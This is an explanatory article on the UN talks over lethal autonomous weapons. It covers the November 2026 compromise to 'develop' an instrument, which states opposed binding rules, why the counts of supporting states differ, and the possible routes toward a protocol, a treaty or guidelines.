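The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but delegates argued over a few words until about half past four on Saturday morning, when they reached a compromise. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said participants had agreed on "develop" instead. Nakamitsu and Thöni also used "elaborate".

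#### Who blocked what

Reports agree that the United States and Russia opposed a binding mandate, and Reuters adds Israel, but they differ on how much each country contributed to the result. According to LB.ua's account of a Guardian report, Russia actively obstructed stronger limits and dragged out the talks, while the United States also withheld its support for binding rules. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), relaying AP, reports that advocacy groups blamed both countries. After the September session, the philanthropic group Lex International had also counted India among the key opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

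These accounts can all be true, because obstructing procedure is different from opposing a treaty. The evidence that Russia held up the procedure is fairly good. It is harder to say which delegations refused the word "negotiate", because Thöni did not name them. Decisions by consensus also leave no voting record, and a government that would have objected can stay silent once another has objected.

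#### What the mandate allows

The expert group has two years to develop an instrument. It is also to recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons can be prohibited under IHL and which can only be regulated.

This is a modest advance on the previous mandate, under which the group formulated only "elements" of an instrument and was not to prejudge its nature. The group is now supposed to produce the instrument and address its nature. The timetable is closer to the campaigners' one year than to the Americans' five, but neither side got its way on legal form.

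The choice of verb does not settle the form either. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, while the experts in Geneva could spend much of their two years arguing over whether they are writing one.

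A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu called the mandate a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument "is still open".

### Why the counts of supporters differ

Reports on the talks give very different numbers of states in favour, mostly because they count different things.

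| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 42 in September 2025 | States that jointly declared the draft ready for negotiations |
| 76, of which 70 are parties, in September 2026 | States that have said they support moving to negotiations |
| About 100, or over 100, in November 2026 | States that wanted binding rules, according to Reuters and the Guardian |
| 130 | Countries that Stop Killer Robots counts as favouring a binding instrument, in any forum |
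| 163 in October 2026 | States behind a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee |

The smaller counts use stricter criteria. The 76 states all support negotiations in the near future, while the 130 can include a state that once called for a treaty in a speech, even if it has no view on the Geneva text. Ukraine, whose drones are more autonomous than almost any other country's, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, LB.ua reports.

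The ICRC reports that 163 states voted for the resolution, which it describes as a call to negotiate "an instrument". A state could vote for that and still prefer a non-binding instrument. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of these states had no say in the decision in Geneva. The votes show broad political support, but not that all 163 governments would sign a treaty.

Support in the General Assembly has also been fairly flat. The committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in 2023, and Stop Killer Robots reports 156 for the one in 2025. The wordings differed, so the totals are only roughly comparable. But the group of states willing to negotiate in Geneva has grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties in this group in August 2026, and a few weeks later the group had 70, or 55 per cent of all parties.

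### The routes from here

#### A protocol to the Geneva convention

A protocol is the only route where the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are already taking part in the talks. The expert group has a text to start from, and its members include military and technical specialists. The drawback is that decisions require consensus, so objectors can demand weaker wording in return for letting a text pass, as happened in September.

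Each party to the convention chooses which protocols to accept, so Russia could allow a new one to be adopted and never join it. A veto is therefore less necessary than it looks. But a state outside a protocol still faces stigma and the risk that lawyers will cite the text as evidence of customary law. Turkey's careful reservations in September show that governments take this second risk seriously even for a non-binding document.

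Supporters could also move faster by having the UN call a negotiating conference under Article 8. Seventy parties support negotiations, five more than the majority needed, so supporters would lose that majority if six of them preferred not to confront Washington or Moscow. Even with a majority, supporters might be unable to finish the talks, because the convention provides for states to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus.

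Even if states agreed on a protocol, it would take effect only six months after twenty of them had accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force, as did a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions. If states adopted a text in November 2028 and ratified it at the same pace, it would bind the first states in the second half of 2031.

#### A treaty outside the convention

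Willing states could convene their own conference, as they did for landmines, and adopt a text by majority vote. They could include the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and nobody could cut either in the last hours. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for such a process.

The main drawback is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away, and some of the 76 might too. Several of the 76 are NATO members that fight alongside American forces. They are ready to negotiate in a forum where Washington has a veto, but they might not be in one where it doesn't.

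The possibility of leaving can still help supporters inside the convention. Russia presumably cares about other forums, since it warns against them. If it believes that seventy or more states would otherwise write a stricter treaty on their own, it may prefer a weak protocol to none. The threat works only if those states have a host country, money and a date, and none of them has publicly offered all three.

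#### A General Assembly process

The General Assembly could set up negotiations open to all 193 UN members, including those that never joined the Geneva convention. It held two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. An Assembly conference could also discuss policing, human rights and ethics more easily than a body devoted to the law of war.

The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty over the objections of a few states, but a vote does not make an unwilling military power join. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and within a week the assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

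The resolution that received 163 votes in October 2026 does not bind any state by itself, but the same votes would be more than enough to start such a process. Some of that support might be lost, since some governments that vote for general resolutions would hesitate to back a conference that competes with the Geneva group during its two-year mandate.

#### A non-binding text

The expert group could instead recommend a declaration or guidelines. Turkey wants any document to remain a framework that records where states agree, and the American proposal took a similar approach. Such a text could take effect as soon as states adopted it, without ratification. Experts could revise it, like other voluntary rules, when the technology changes.

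Non-binding guidelines could also draw in armies that would reject a protocol, although the United States showed in A Coruña that it may refuse even a voluntary list of principles. Guidelines cannot create a legal obligation that outlasts a change of government. States would lose little by adopting them as a first step if they also set a date for treaty talks. Without a date, opponents of a treaty could cite the guidelines in 2028 as proof that the subject had been dealt with.
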